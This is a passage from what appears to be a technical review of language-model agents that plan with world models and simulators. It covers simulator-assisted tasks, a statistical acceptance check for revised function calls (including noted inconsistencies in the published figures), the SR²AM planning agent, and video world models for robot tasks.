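Since the simulator made no errors, the agents' use of it must have caused the harm. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the whole loss is due to the planner. Some agents repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without carrying them out. Others misread the simulated results or lost track of the task. Simulation helped mainly when it improved an agent's plan or its understanding of the current state. GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent.

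Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but this may be because agents call the simulator more when a task is hard. In the paper's pseudocode, each simulated action also uses up one of a limited number of turns. If the experiments worked this way, an agent that simulated every action had only half its turns left for acting, and this rule caused some of the harm.

The experiments also included questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it. The two Llama models used it for more than a third of the questions, but no model's average accuracy changed by more than about one percentage point. Many requests to the generator were vague, and it returned ambiguous pictures that confused the models further.

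None of the models was specifically trained to use a simulator. The two that gained in the first set of tasks, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, were the newest in the study, so current models may do better. The researchers suggest that agents simulate several alternatives and compare them, because the tested models often used the simulator only to confirm a guess.

### Following the model only after a check

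Zhu and colleagues applied their rule to agents that write function calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. The rule accepts a predicted gain only if it exceeds the possible error. A small language model first writes a call. Qwen-AgentWorld then proposes a revised call and predicts its consequences, and the rule determines which call to use.

1. The world model compares the revised call with the original several times and gives each comparison a score between −1 and 1. The average, S, is the predicted gain.
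2. The check subtracts an allowance for chance, ξ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/L), where L is the number of comparisons and δ is the accepted risk of error.
3. It also subtracts an allowance, B, for the world model's own mistakes. To set B, the researchers took 20 per cent of each benchmark's requests and compared the predicted gains with the actual ones, which they calculated from the correct answers. B is larger for requests on which the world model seems less reliable.
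4. The revised call replaces the original only if S − ξ − B is above zero.

With ten comparisons and δ = 0.05, for example, ξ is 0.77, so a revision passes only if the world model consistently rates it much higher.

The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B completed correctly on three benchmarks. The requests used to set B are not included.

| Rule | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
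|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the revision | 69.12 | 64.96 | 56.29 | 63.46 |
| Always use the revision | 22.50 | 66.73 | 63.21 | 50.81 |
| Use it if it passes the check | 78.12 | 98.62 | 98.11 | 91.62 |

The averages for a second model, Qwen3-8B, follow the same pattern, at 73.95, 50.66 and 92.03 per cent.

However, the published figures are inconsistent. On BFCL v4, only 22.50 per cent of Llama's revised calls are correct, and the check rejects 44.38 per cent of the revisions. Even if the check accepted every correct revision, and the original call was correct whenever it rejected a revision, the success rate could be at most 66.88 per cent, but the reported rate is 78.12 per cent.

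The same problem appears on API-Bank. A simpler rule, which accepts a revision when the world model is confident, accepted 99.61 per cent of the revisions there, so it should score almost the same as always accepting them. The reported scores, however, are 88.58 and 66.73 per cent respectively. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the benefit of the check is uncertain. The drop from 63.46 to 50.81 per cent doesn't depend on the acceptance rates, so it is better evidence that following a world model unconditionally can do harm.

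The check also used the correct answers to a fifth of the requests and repeated evaluations by the world model, neither of which the agent had on its own. The smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld has 35 billion parameters and the agents have 8 billion, so part of any gain may come from consulting a larger model. This makes it hard to interpret the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 84.61 per cent on the same benchmarks.

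### Learning when to plan

An agent can also learn when simulation is worthwhile. SR²AM, the agent with a configurator that Deng and colleagues built, uses a single language model to regulate, plan and act. At each turn, the agent can make a new plan, continue the current one or act directly. Each plan is text that alternates between proposed actions and predicted states.

For the larger version of SR²AM, which has 30 billion parameters, Deng and colleagues collected 10,787 examples of a stronger model's reasoning and had a language model add explicit plans to them. They trained this version on the examples and then improved it by reinforcement learning.

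SR²AM answered an average of 71.3 per cent of questions correctly at the first attempt across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web search. MiroThinker, an agent of the same size that reasons without explicit plans, averaged 74.2 per cent but used 11,295 reasoning tokens per task, compared with SR²AM's 5,518. SR²AM used 26 to 95 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than each of the strong agents of about its size.

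Reinforcement learning increased the average planning horizon by 22.8 per cent, while the share of turns with a plan rose only from 84.4 to 86.4 per cent. Most plans still covered just one step, but the share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3 to 14.9 per cent.

Deng and colleagues removed parts of the training examples to test whether the simulated states made SR²AM accurate and efficient. They ran this test on a sample of the benchmark questions, before reinforcement learning.

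| Training examples | Correct answers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans as ordinary text, without the sequence of predicted states | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| A plan at every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| Plans only, without the original reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| The original reasoning only | 65.3% | 3,844 |

Removing the explicit sequence of actions and predicted states lowered performance by only 1.4 percentage points, although the ordinary text may still have contained informal predictions. Training on the original reasoning without any added plans worked almost as well as training on the complete examples and led to 22 per cent fewer tokens. Much of SR²AM's token saving over other agents may therefore come from the reasoning it learned to imitate. But letting the agent skip planning also saved tokens compared with planning at every turn.

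Planning seemed to help more in a test with an 8-billion-parameter version. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it got 56.2 per cent of answers right, while the model it was built from got 47.6 per cent without the planning structure. But the planning version had a head start from supervised training. When Deng and colleagues gave versions with and without the structure supervised training based on the same teacher model, the version with the structure scored 1.2 to 3.5 points higher. They did not measure how accurate the predicted states were.

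### Planning with generated video

Text can leave out details that matter for physical tasks, such as an object's exact position. In *World Reasoning Arena*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined the language model o3 with world models that predict images or compressed versions of them. At each step, o3 proposed actions and picked the one whose predicted result seemed closest to the goal. Human raters judged whether the agent completed the task.

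The table shows the change in success rate compared with o3 alone, in percentage points.

| World model | 15 household tasks | 47 tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 1 | +6.7 | −2.1 |
| Cosmos 2 | 0 | +4.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −6.7 | +10.6 |
| PAN | +26.7 | +23.4 |

The planner was the same in every row, so its benefit from simulation depended heavily on the model. PAN was also the best at predicting the result of a single robot action, scoring 56.1 against 31.1 for Cosmos 2. But the samples are small. Each household task counts for 6.7 points, and PAN's gain on these tasks comes from only four of them. The team that designed the benchmark also built PAN, so an independent test would be more convincing.

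In later tests reported in *PAN 2* (2026), about two in three simulated plans contained at least one step that the model didn't carry out, even with the best models. Modest errors are enough to cause this, since a model that carries out each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others, completes only about a third of five-step plans. A planner that compares such simulations may be judging a different plan from the one it would execute.

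Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as world models in 31 environments. Success depended mainly on a few key steps, and the total number of steps only weakly predicted a task's difficulty. Combining several of the world model's functions, such as proposing actions and checking a policy, tended to make the results less stable and partly hid the difference between GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o-mini.
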